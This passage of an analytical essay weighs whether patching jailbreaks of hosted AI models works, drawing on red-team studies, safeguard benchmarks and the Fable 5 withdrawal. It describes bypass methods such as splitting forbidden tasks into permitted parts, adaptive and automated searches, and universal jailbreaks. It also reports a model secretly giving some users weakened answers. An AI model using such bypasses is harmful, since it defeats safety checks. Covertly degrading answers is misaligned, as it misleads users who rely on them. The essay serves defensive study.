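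Together, the studies give the fifth premise modest support for software. Patching seems to reduce the number of old flaws over years when the code is otherwise unchanged. Software companies can tolerate this slow decline because most individual flaws do limited damage.

### A memory bug and a jailbreak compared

One of the October flaws in PHP is an example of a separable defect. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that if a request hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, the program could leave data half-prepared and later treat it as valid. This corrupted the program's memory, and under the right conditions an attacker could use it to run code on the server.

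A programmer can find the lines of code that cause a software bug and correct them. Researchers rely on this link between flaws and particular lines. Shi and colleagues, for example, traced the lines changed by each patch back through the version history to estimate when the flaw was introduced. A language model's refusals instead depend on billions of numbers that training adjusted together, and nobody can point to the one that let a jailbreak through. The software around a model does have ordinary bugs that programmers can fix, such as the one that let extra text past Anthropic's output classifier. But to block Amazon's technique on Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour.

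Programmers also agree that a program should never treat half-prepared data as valid, whatever the program is for. There is no equally exact rule for what a model should refuse. Willison quotes Moussouris as calling what Fable 5 did for Amazon's researchers "the model working as intended", but Anthropic's new classifier blocks it. So people can disagree about whether the company repaired a defect or removed a feature. A written list of forbidden content doesn't settle this, because the work is dual-use. Software has borderline cases too. Ozment and Schechter found a few reports that were really about improving a design, but these were exceptions.

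PHP's maintainers can check a repair by running the original exploit against the corrected code. They can also read the code and work out why no other input will reach the fault, though they sometimes get this wrong, as the incomplete October fix shows. A developer who patches a jailbreak can only try many versions of the technique and count how many succeed. Anthropic's figure of over 99% comes from a count like this.

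The biggest difference is in how many variants one correction can stop. Thousands of different requests might trigger the PHP flaw, but they all pass through the same faulty code, so one correction stops them all. People can reword a forbidden request without limit, and the rewordings share no single fault that a developer could correct. Resilient Cyber reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. As Resilient Cyber describes it, Vassilev's result guarantees that a successful prompt exists, but doesn't establish how long an attacker would need to find one or whether the answer would be of any use. The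 choice between patching and withdrawal depends much more on those two questions.

So the first premise is false if it means that a jailbreak has a cause the developer can remove. A weaker version is true, because a developer can identify one technique and block most uses of it without retraining the whole model.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has published a similar warning about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads for its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can fix the underlying flaw with parameterised queries, which make the database treat whatever the user typed as data and never as a command. SQL injection attacks peaked around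 2010 and are now rare. A language model does not separate data from instructions in this way, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and warns against filters that block known phrases.

This argument applies only partly to jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the attack is in the user's own instructions, so even a perfect barrier between instructions and data would not help, and the model would still have to judge whether to comply. David C's preferred remedy is to use ordinary code to limit what a fooled system can do. That works when the attacker wants the model to delete files or send emails, but does little when the answer itself is dangerous.

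SQL injection also shows a limit of the comparison with software. Websites became safer after a decade of breaches because programmers adopted better defaults, such as parameterised queries, that closed off the whole class of attack. Without those defaults, they might still be fixing web pages one at a time. Nobody has found a comparable defence against jailbreaks.

### Spam filters and malware detection

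Patching jailbreaks is more like filtering spam or malware than fixing bugs. A spam filter learns from examples to estimate how likely a message is to be spam, and when spammers change their wording, the email provider retrains it. Antivirus software detects malicious programs that resemble known ones, so criminals alter their programs until it no longer detects them. Defenders in both fields do not expect to finish, and they judge a filter by how much bad material it lets through and how much good material it blocks. Making a filter stricter usually reduces the first but increases the second.

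On this view, a jailbreak is a miss by a filter that everyone knew would sometimes miss. In June, officials reportedly demanded that Anthropic produce guardrails nobody can bypass, which would be like demanding a spam filter that never lets spam through. It would be more sensible to set a maximum miss rate and a minimum amount of effort that a successful attack must require.

But the comparison is weaker support for keeping a model online than it first seems. Email providers can tolerate missing some spam because one message does almost no harm, and a spammer has to get thousands delivered to make money. Someone who wants a working attack on a hospital's network may need only one good answer from a model. Malware is a better comparison, since a single missed program can cripple a company. Sensible companies therefore don't rely on detection alone, but also keep backups and restrict what each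 employee's account can access.

Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails*, which deals with prompt injection, likens AI guardrails to web application firewalls. These firewalls block requests to a website that resemble known attacks. Red Hat considers them useful for covering holes that a site's owners can't properly repair, but at best a safety net. A website's owners can at least try to secure the application behind the firewall, whereas AI developers don't yet know how to build a model that would be safe without guardrails.

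Red Hat adds that a small guard model may be unable to decode a disguised request that the larger model behind it can interpret, a problem spam filters mostly don't have. A guard as capable as the main model would catch more but would make every answer slower and more expensive. Anthropic's newer check on the main model's internal computations may avoid part of this problem, since it uses what that model has already worked out.

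### What changes when the developer runs the model

The third premise fits AI developers better than most software companies. Installed software stays vulnerable until each user installs the fix, which Shi and colleagues note can be long after its release. PHP's users, for example, had to find, install and check a fix in a hurry. Users of a hosted model don't have to do any of this or even know about the problem.

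Rescorla's analysis shows how much this is worth. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that no attacker yet knows about. Let *p* be the probability that an attacker would later find it independently. If that happens, the attacker does some damage in secret, *C*<sub>priv</sub>, and more follows once the flaw becomes public and other attackers go after machines without the fix, *C*<sub>pub</sub>. Publishing the flaw along with a fix avoids the secret phase but brings on the public one for certain. It therefore reduces the expected damage only if

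*p* × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>.

If *p* is 5%, the secret damage would have to be more than 19 times the public damage for publishing to make sense. This was why Rescorla doubted that finding and disclosing flaws did much good. But he added that the calculation would change if companies could fix flaws without revealing them, or if patches were installed automatically.

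The developer of a hosted model can patch a jailbreak without announcing it, and no machines stay unpatched, so *C*<sub>pub</sub> falls to almost nothing and the inequality holds for practically any value of *p*. Attackers also can't download the patch and study it for clues, as Rescorla had heard they did with ordinary software, although they will notice when a technique stops working. Leaving aside the drawbacks for legitimate users, patching a hosted model is nearly always worth doing.

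Fixing a reported jailbreak avoids damage of roughly *p* × *C*<sub>priv</sub>, which is large if the technique is already spreading among criminals and tiny if nobody else would have found it. If there are as many jailbreaks as the endless rewordings suggest, many of those that researchers report will be ones nobody else would have found.

The patch must also be quick to make. Anthropic needed at most 19 days to make one for Fable 5, whereas one of the PHP flaws took months, but one case is weak evidence of how quickly harder jailbreaks can be patched. The patch protected only Anthropic's models, so any other developer whose safeguards have the same weakness has to make its own.

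The third premise fails completely for open-weight models. PHP's maintainers could expect website owners to want the fix, because the owners were the ones at risk. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it has no reason to install a patch that would stop them.

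## What a patch changes and what it costs legitimate users

The fourth premise in the argument for patching is that a patch fixes the vulnerability without burdening legitimate users too much. Whether it does depends on what the developer changes, which can be anything from one line in a filter to the model itself.

### Blocking a phrase or banning an account

The simplest patch is a rule that rejects any request containing particular text. A developer can add one within minutes, and it works well when a jailbreak spreads as a fixed passage that people copy and paste. Hardly any legitimate user will type the same passage by accident. But anyone who changes a few words gets past the rule. The developer can widen it with a regular expression, a pattern that matches many similar strings, though a wide enough pattern also matches harmless text.

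Banning an account is about as quick, once the developer has noticed the misuse. A ban stops every technique the banned person knows, including ones the developer has never seen, but only until that person opens another account. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the launch announcement for Fable 5's successor, describes companies that try to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, often through thousands of fake accounts. Banning one of those accounts does little to stop the copying.

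To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic also charges for biology requests that its classifiers block before the model has produced anything, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. It does this only in the categories where its classifiers make the fewest mistakes, which don't include cybersecurity.

### Retraining a classifier on one example

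A trained classifier can recognise rewordings that no list of strings would include. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) measured how well this works when the developer has seen only one successful example of each kind of jailbreak. It tested six published families of attack on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each with a separate classifier that screened incoming requests. Some attacks used a second AI model to rework a request until it succeeded, while others disguised the request as a different task or built up to it over a conversation.

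For each family, the researchers had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of the successful example, aimed at other harmful requests. They used these to build five defences, including a set of regular expressions and a retrained version of the classifier. They then ran two new sets of attacks, one using the same techniques on new requests and the other using altered techniques that the defences had not encountered.

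The retrained classifier did best, reducing the success rate of the familiar attacks by 99.6% and of the altered ones by 93.6%, averaged across the models. The regular expressions also cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered versions. Most of the classifier's advantage came from the imitations. When the researchers retrained it on the original examples alone, 12% of attacks across both sets succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of imitations.

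Retraining hardly increased the number of harmless requests that the system refused. That result is less reassuring than it looks, because the harmless requests came from a collection of ChatGPT conversations from which inappropriate content had already been removed. The researchers also used requests from this collection to retrain the classifier, so it was tested on the kind of traffic it had been trained on. A programmer's question about how to close a security hole would be a much harder case. The altered attacks were also a fairly easy test, because the researchers had chosen them in advance and nobody studied the patched system to find a way around it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do so.

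Anthropic's 2026 classifiers use a similar method on a larger scale. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges about hacking, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and then repeatedly added new attacks from automated red-teamers. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for Amazon's technique is close to what Peng and colleagues got on familiar attacks. Their lower figure for altered attacks is probably a better guide to how well the classifiers work once an attacker adapts, and even that may be optimistic.

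Retraining also can't help much when each request is unobjectionable on its own. Trajectory Labs, a firm Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1, sent the model more than 6,500 requests in about 74 hours of testing. Anthropic reports that in ten sessions the testers split a forbidden task into parts that its rules allow, and that four of these sessions produced a working exploit. In all four, the testers needed a second, weaker model for the critical steps, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well unaided. If that is right, the technique gives an attacker little advantage. But a classifier that blocked those parts would have to block ordinary bug fixes and explanations for everyone.

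### Training the model to refuse

The developer can instead retrain the model itself to refuse. This is usually the slowest patch because retraining can affect everything else the model does, so the developer has to test it all again. But the main model may detect a disguised harmful request that a small classifier misses.

More training doesn't reliably improve refusals, however. When Anthropic tested its models on clearly harmful requests with the classifiers switched off, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.7% of them and Fable 5 to 96.9%. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and some of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail. Its reviewers also found that in long conversations, Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier.

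A faster way to change the model's behaviour is to edit the system prompt, the instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, the share of Fable 5.1's responses that were harmless rose to 99.5%. Wrongful refusals of sensitive but harmless questions also rose slightly, from none to 0.34%. But businesses that build on the model through Anthropic's programming interface write their own system prompts, so a change to the app's prompt doesn't reach them.

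In the same test, the model on its own refused almost nothing that it should have answered. This suggests that most of the wrongful blocks users complain about come from the classifiers around the model.

### What a stricter threshold does

A developer can also make an existing classifier stricter by lowering the threshold at which it blocks. This means changing one number, so the developer can do it almost immediately, and it gives some protection even against techniques nobody has reported. But the classifier will also block more harmless requests that look slightly suspicious.

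Harmful requests are rare, which makes this cost larger than the percentages suggest. Take an illustrative example, with invented numbers, in which a model gets 100 million requests a day and 1,000 of them are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest stops 990 harmful requests and about a million harmless ones. The developer could also choose a looser or a stricter threshold:

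| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Number of harmless requests blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Looser | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 50 | about 100,000 |
| Middle | 99% | 1% | 990 | 10 | about 1 million |
| Stricter | 99.9% | 5% | 999 | 1 | about 5 million |

Moving from the looser threshold to the middle one blocks about 22,500 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops, and moving from the middle to the stricter one blocks about 444,000 more for each. The stricter threshold could be worth it if one of the nine extra harmful requests it stops might have led to an epidemic, but not if they would have produced slightly better phishing emails.

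Even at the middle threshold, only about one blocked request in a thousand is harmful. If a developer banned every user after a single block, almost all of the banned users would be innocent. Changing the threshold can improve this ratio only by letting more harmful requests through. To avoid that tradeoff, the developer has to train a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from legitimate ones.

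The threshold can also vary by user. Vaughan (2026), who writes about OpenAI's coding tool Codex, reports that OpenAI gives vetted security professionals less sensitive classifiers and no longer switches them to a weaker model. Some applicants for this access waited weeks, and in at least one reported case false positives blocked the verification process.

### The safety margin

Anthropic chose a strict threshold for Fable 5. In the document on its safeguards, Anthropic divides requests related to hacking into four groups. It prohibits the first group outright, which includes writing ransomware. It also blocks the second, which is high-risk dual-use work such as breaking into a system to test its defences. The third is low-risk dual-use work, which includes finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic isn't very worried about this group but still blocks a large fraction of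 it. The fourth is benign work, such as debugging, which the classifiers are meant to allow but sometimes block by mistake.

The safety margin consists mostly of the low-risk group, along with some benign work. It is meant to separate the point where the classifier starts blocking from the requests that could do real harm. Someone who barely gets past the classifier gets something Anthropic blocks but does not consider dangerous. On 30 June, Anthropic said all jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were of this minor kind.

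With a wider margin, a developer forbids more harmless work, so people will more often get such work past the classifier and can truthfully report a bypass. Amazon's finding was at least partly an example of this.

The four groups also affect what Anthropic counts as a false positive. Its classifiers are working as intended when they block a hired security tester, so the block isn't a false positive, even though the tester has the system owner's permission and a legitimate use for the model. Anthropic's false-positive figures therefore leave out some of the legitimate use that its classifiers block.

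The strict safeguards seem to have made attacks harder. SC Media reports that in Anthropic's own tests, an automated attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and the result doesn't separate the effect of the margin from other differences between the two systems.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

Rerouting makes a strict threshold easier to tolerate, because users whose requests are blocked still get an answer, though a weaker one. It is quick to set up if the developer already has a suitable older model. It also limits uplift. When Anthropic ran its hacking tests on Fable 5.1, the classifiers rerouted requests to Opus 4.8 so consistently that the two models performed almost identically. Rerouting offers no protection if a jailbreak gets past the classifier, because the stronger model then answers.

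The inconvenience to legitimate users can last beyond one answer. According to Anthropic's help page, after a switch the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, and the original request may then trigger another switch. The classifiers also check files, search results and saved memories, so text that somebody else wrote can set them off. The weaker model has its own safeguards and may also block the request.

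How much capability users lose depends partly on how testers count refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic knowledge. Fable 5 stayed at or near the top of rankings where Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but dropped significantly where testers counted refusals as failures.

At launch, Anthropic hid its safeguard for one category of request. When users asked about building frontier AI models, Fable 5 gave some of them worse answers without telling them. The company reversed this within days and apologised. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. Visible blocks give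 attackers useful feedback, but an honest user cannot tell when an answer has been deliberately weakened and may rely on it.

### Fable 5 after its return

The clearest measurement of how much the June patch reduced Fable 5's performance comes from the company Mercor, which ran the same test at the model's launch and after its return. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on a set of software engineering tasks fell by about 10 points, to 54.8%, though it still ranked first, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 45.3%. Almost all of the loss was in tasks that require diagnosing faults in a running system from its logs and other records, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. The score on tasks that involved connecting pieces of software fell by only two points, and the score on a separate test of office work for professional services hardly changed.

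Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier. That explanation fits the pattern well, but comparing two dates can't rule out other changes. Anthropic lists debugging as benign work, but a classifier can't easily distinguish it from hacking. Willison argues that security flaws are the most important kind of bug for a coding model to fix.

it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* collects similar complaints from users, including reports that the model switched to Opus 4.8 when developers asked it to look for unused lines of code. C, C++ and Rust programmers seemed to have the most trouble, and words such as "unsafe" and "hook" in a project could be enough to cause a switch. "Unsafe" is an ordinary keyword in Rust, so if these reports are right, the classifier was partly reacting to vocabulary. Reddit posts can't establish how common the problem was, since people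 who have no trouble seldom write about it.

Some complaints were about restrictions that predated the patch. Anthropic had blocked almost all biology from the start, but according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users thought the model had become worse at basic biology since its first release. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test from before the withdrawal, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to the model, and the classifiers blocked 43 of them. They blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of 15 in virology. They blocked none of the 15 on computer security, or of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The samples are tiny, but chance is unlikely to explain why all 15 high-school biology questions were blocked.

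Anthropic narrowed the biology block in early August. Over several weeks, it rewrote the list of permitted and forbidden content with advice from experts, produced new training data from that list and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught dangerous research. Most questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so the update helped patients and students much more than it helped professional biologists.

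The cybersecurity classifiers took longer. When Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, Anthropic said that users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5. Some of the improvement came from more accurate classifiers. Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5 but was about as hard to break for an automated attacker with 400 tries at each task. This is decent evidence that a developer can later make a patch less disruptive to legitimate users without giving up the protection.

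The rest of the improvement came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which is most of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June. It still blocks users from generating exploits and from looking for flaws in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to be working without the source code. Within three months of the withdrawal, Anthropic was offering the public much of the behaviour that had led to it.

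By then the blocks had become a commercial problem. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, as saying that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. The problem has since shrunk, but on its help page, which now also covers Fable 5.2, Anthropic still tells people who use the models for routine cybersecurity work to expect frequent switches to a weaker one.

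## Whether patching makes the next jailbreak harder to find

The fifth premise in the argument for patching is that each patch leaves attackers with fewer jailbreaks, or with ones that take longer to find. In ordinary software, patching uses up old flaws only slowly, and people can reword a request to a model without limit. But even if a developer can't eliminate jailbreaks, it can still try to make them too scarce to be worth the work of finding.

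### A model of the search

Suppose that testers try prompts at random and need six hours on average to find a jailbreak. If a patch removes 20% of the jailbreaks, testers come across the rest only 80% as often, so the average search rises to 6 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5 hours. After *n* patches, each of which removes a share *r* of the jailbreaks that remain, the average search takes

6 ÷ (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> hours.

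Ten patches that each remove 20% lengthen the search to about 56 hours. If each removes only 1%, ten patches lengthen it to about 6.6 hours, an increase an attacker would hardly notice.

| Share removed by each patch | Search after 10 patches | Search after 50 patches | Patches needed to double the search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 6.6 hours | 9.9 hours | 69 |
| 5% | 10 hours | 78 hours | 14 |
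| 10% | 17 hours | about 1,160 hours | 7 |
| 20% | 56 hours | about 420,000 hours | 4 |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the result depends heavily on *r*. A rule that blocks one phrase removes a tiny share of jailbreaks, while a classifier retrained on many variations of an attack may remove a whole family.

The model simplifies by assuming that people search at random and with constant effort, and that all jailbreaks are equally easy to find. Testers tend to find the easy jailbreaks first, so early patches should help more than later ones. But after a patch, attackers vary the technique that worked last time, and if other jailbreaks are similar to it, they will need much less than the average time to find one. A new AI model may also have new weaknesses, which would replace some of the jailbreaks that earlier patches removed.

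The average is also for one attacker working alone. If 100 people search independently and each needs 56 hours on average, the first will succeed after about 34 minutes. That matters most if the first person publishes the result.

Automated search undermines the assumption of constant effort the most. A tool that tries prompts ten times as fast would cut the 56-hour search to 5.6 hours and cancel the effect of all ten patches. CNAS says a new era of easier discovery began in February 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, developed an automated method that needs only a model's responses. Until then, hosted models had been hard to attack partly because outsiders couldn't see their internal parameters.

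Developers can automate the search too, and most of them have far more computing power than their attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, which would cost about $700,000 at an assumed price of a dollar an hour. The best jailbreak it found got past all the safeguards on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI added further protections.

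With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under this jailbreak and 83.6% without it. Some older jailbreaks made a model much less capable, which gave defenders a little extra protection, but this one left the model almost as capable as before. The fall from 10% to zero comes from one attack, so it doesn't show how many others the same protections stopped.

### Anthropic's classifiers

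Anthropic's experiments with its Constitutional Classifiers are the best evidence that a developer can make jailbreaks hard to find. Sharma and colleagues trained the classifiers against whole families of attack. They had a language model write examples from their list of permitted and forbidden content, then translated and reworded the examples and combined them with known jailbreak techniques. They also had a language model invent new attacks, and included many harmless requests so that the classifiers would not learn to block everything unusual.

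In Anthropic's prize contest against an early version of its jailbreak classifiers, nobody got more than six of the ten forbidden answers in roughly the detail an unguarded model would give. That version refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later one stopped more than 95% of a set of test jailbreaks, including some unlike those in its training. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computation.

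In a follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four designs. They asked red-teamers to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and called a jailbreak high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. A universal jailbreak had to draw answers to all eight.

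| Design of the safeguards | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts per high-risk jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | about 53,000 | 4 |
| One check that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| A cheap first check, then a fuller one | 569,000 | 5 | about 114,000 | 0 |
| A check on the model's internal computations, then a fuller one | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 |

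The red-teamers took an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks of the oldest design, and 100 hours to find the one that worked on its successor. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest design and found only one high-risk jailbreak, which took the person who found it 30 hours. Attempts per success rose almost fourfold from the first design to the last, about as much as six patches would achieve in the model above if each removed 20%. The share of ordinary traffic the system refused fell from 0.073% to 0.05%, so Anthropic didn't achieve this by making the system stricter for everyone.

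The last row of the table is based on just one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. If the newest design were no better than the oldest, that many attempts would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together provide stronger evidence, with 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest design's rate.

These gains also came from redesigning the safeguards. The oldest design was open to two broad classes of attack, and Anthropic changed the system's structure to deal with both. Patching reported jailbreaks one at a time might achieve much less. But Anthropic learned about those classes by studying reported jailbreaks, so reports can be more useful than the individual patches they lead to.

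Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. A zero in the table therefore means that participants in the programme found nothing with the tools they had.

A count by 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI systems, shows that old jailbreaks stop working. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 jailbreaks worked on Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The withdrawal of Fable 5 cut the testing short, so 11 is a minimum. All 11 were known before Fable 5 came out, so the count doesn't measure how long it would take to find a new jailbreak.

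### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The institute's researchers attack new models and report how long it takes to find a jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) summarises their results up to December 2025. They broke every system they tested, but for some models the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. In the model above, that 42-fold increase would take about 17 patches at 20% each. Davies credits the developers' engineering work, since a model's general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks.

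In April 2026 the institute tested GPT-5.5 before its release. According to OpenAI, the testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final repair because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. This is the best-documented jailbreak of GPT-5.5, and nobody has published evidence that the repaired safeguards withstood the testers who found it.

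CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the institute also developed a jailbreak for single questions to Fable 5 within hours and extended it to long autonomous tasks within days. The second result is more worrying for computer security, because a serious attack usually takes many steps.

OpenAI and the institute put GPT-5.6, released in July, through several rounds of testing and repair. In every round, often within hours, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking that seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. By launch OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each one, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI's huge automated search had either missed these jailbreaks or not yet led to protections that stopped them.

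The testers had help that a criminal would not have. OpenAI let them read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, gave them the exact wording of its rules, and showed them immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An attacker without this information would probably need longer, though nobody has measured how much longer.

A few rounds of testing can't establish that *r* is close to zero. If the average search starts at six hours, three patches that each remove 20% would raise it only to about 12 hours, which OpenAI could still describe as "within hours". To distinguish a patch that removes 20% from one that removes 1%, the institute would have to publish the time for each round and keep the testers and their level of access the same. It would also need many more rounds, because search times vary a lot by chance.

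The institute's results on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 differ from those of Anthropic's bounty programme partly because they concern hacking, where harmful requests look more like ordinary work. Bounty participants looked for help with weapons of mass destruction. In OpenAI's own tests on difficult examples, the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases but only 80.6% of the hacking cases. Davies found a similar gap in 2025, when jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours and those for other harmful content took ten minutes. Patching may therefore make jailbreaks scarce in biology long before it does in computer security.

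Attackers who adapt to a defence also succeed much more often than fixed tests suggest. In the 2025 paper *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. A developer who tests a patch only on attacks that predate it will therefore probably overestimate how well it works. The 90% figure can't be assumed to apply to Fable 5, because the defences in the study were less elaborate than the stacked safeguards around a commercial model.

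### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared the cost of breaking different companies' models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Its researchers assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. They combined these at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations. The requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any area, a looser standard than Anthropic's.

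| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, gives the lower bound for the last two models and puts the cost for Grok at $24 in hacking, its weakest area. All these costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Someone who had to build it would pay much more, so the figures are better for ranking the models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

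Finding no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 among 1,000 random combinations is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so even at a much lower rate, thousands could still work. But how long an attacker has to search depends on the rate rather than the total. At the rate Timm and colleagues measured for Grok, a random search finds a universal jailbreak about once in every 16 combinations, while at 0.3% it would take more than 300 on average.

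The comparison also deliberately leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, although Timm and colleagues consider them particularly effective against well-defended models. This omission explains how GPT-5.5 could do so well. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for it in six hours, but FAR.AI found none when it tested the model about two months later, in late June. OpenAI's updates in between may have helped, but the institute's adaptive methods are also much harder to resist than a fixed list of attacks.

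Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public jailbreaks because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of popular ones. The techniques still worked when reworded. The researchers also found that between Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5, the number of expert-chosen jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to none, while the number in each of the other four areas stayed about the same or rose. Whatever SpaceXAI changed for biology did not protect the model in the other areas.

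FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard for safeguards: none of the known or easily discovered jailbreaks in its collection should reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can meet this standard with defences that others have publicly described and already use, so a model that fails it is more vulnerable than it needs to be. An adaptive attacker may still get past the safeguards of a model that passes. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, which supports the fifth premise as long as the developer keeps investing.

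More recent tests suggest that the gap between developers persists. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the rate for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Neon's rate for biological weapons was 6.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success on chemical weapons after about 50 tries with Astra and 12 with Neon. One success is far less than a universal jailbreak, so these figures aren't comparable with FAR.AI's.

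In the same month, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that a single reusable jailbreak got harmful help from the model on up to 99.4% of requests, compared with 0.3% when they asked directly. The model's training to refuse plain requests gave little protection against the jailbreak, so testing only plain requests would have made its safeguards look much stronger than they were.

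For open-weight models, the supply of jailbreaks for a given version doesn't shrink. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's report on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that once someone shares a working jailbreak, people can use it indefinitely on the copies they have downloaded. Those copies aren't patched, so finding a working jailbreak can only get easier as people publish what they find.

### What the impossibility proofs establish

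*LLM Censorship*, a 2023 paper by Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, proved that no filter can stop every jailbreak. The proof concerns filters that read a model's answers and try to block those with a forbidden meaning. It assumes that the model can follow any instructions for transforming text, including instructions that work like a computer program. Computer scientists have long known that no general procedure can determine what an arbitrary program will do, and the paper extended this limit to the meaning of a model's output, showing that no filter can judge every possible answer correctly.

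The paper's second argument, which doesn't rely on the theory of computation, is that a user may be able to build a forbidden answer from parts that are each permitted. A filter that examines one part at a time has no good reason to block any of them. Trajectory Labs encountered a practical version of this problem when it tested Fable 5.1 by splitting up forbidden tasks.

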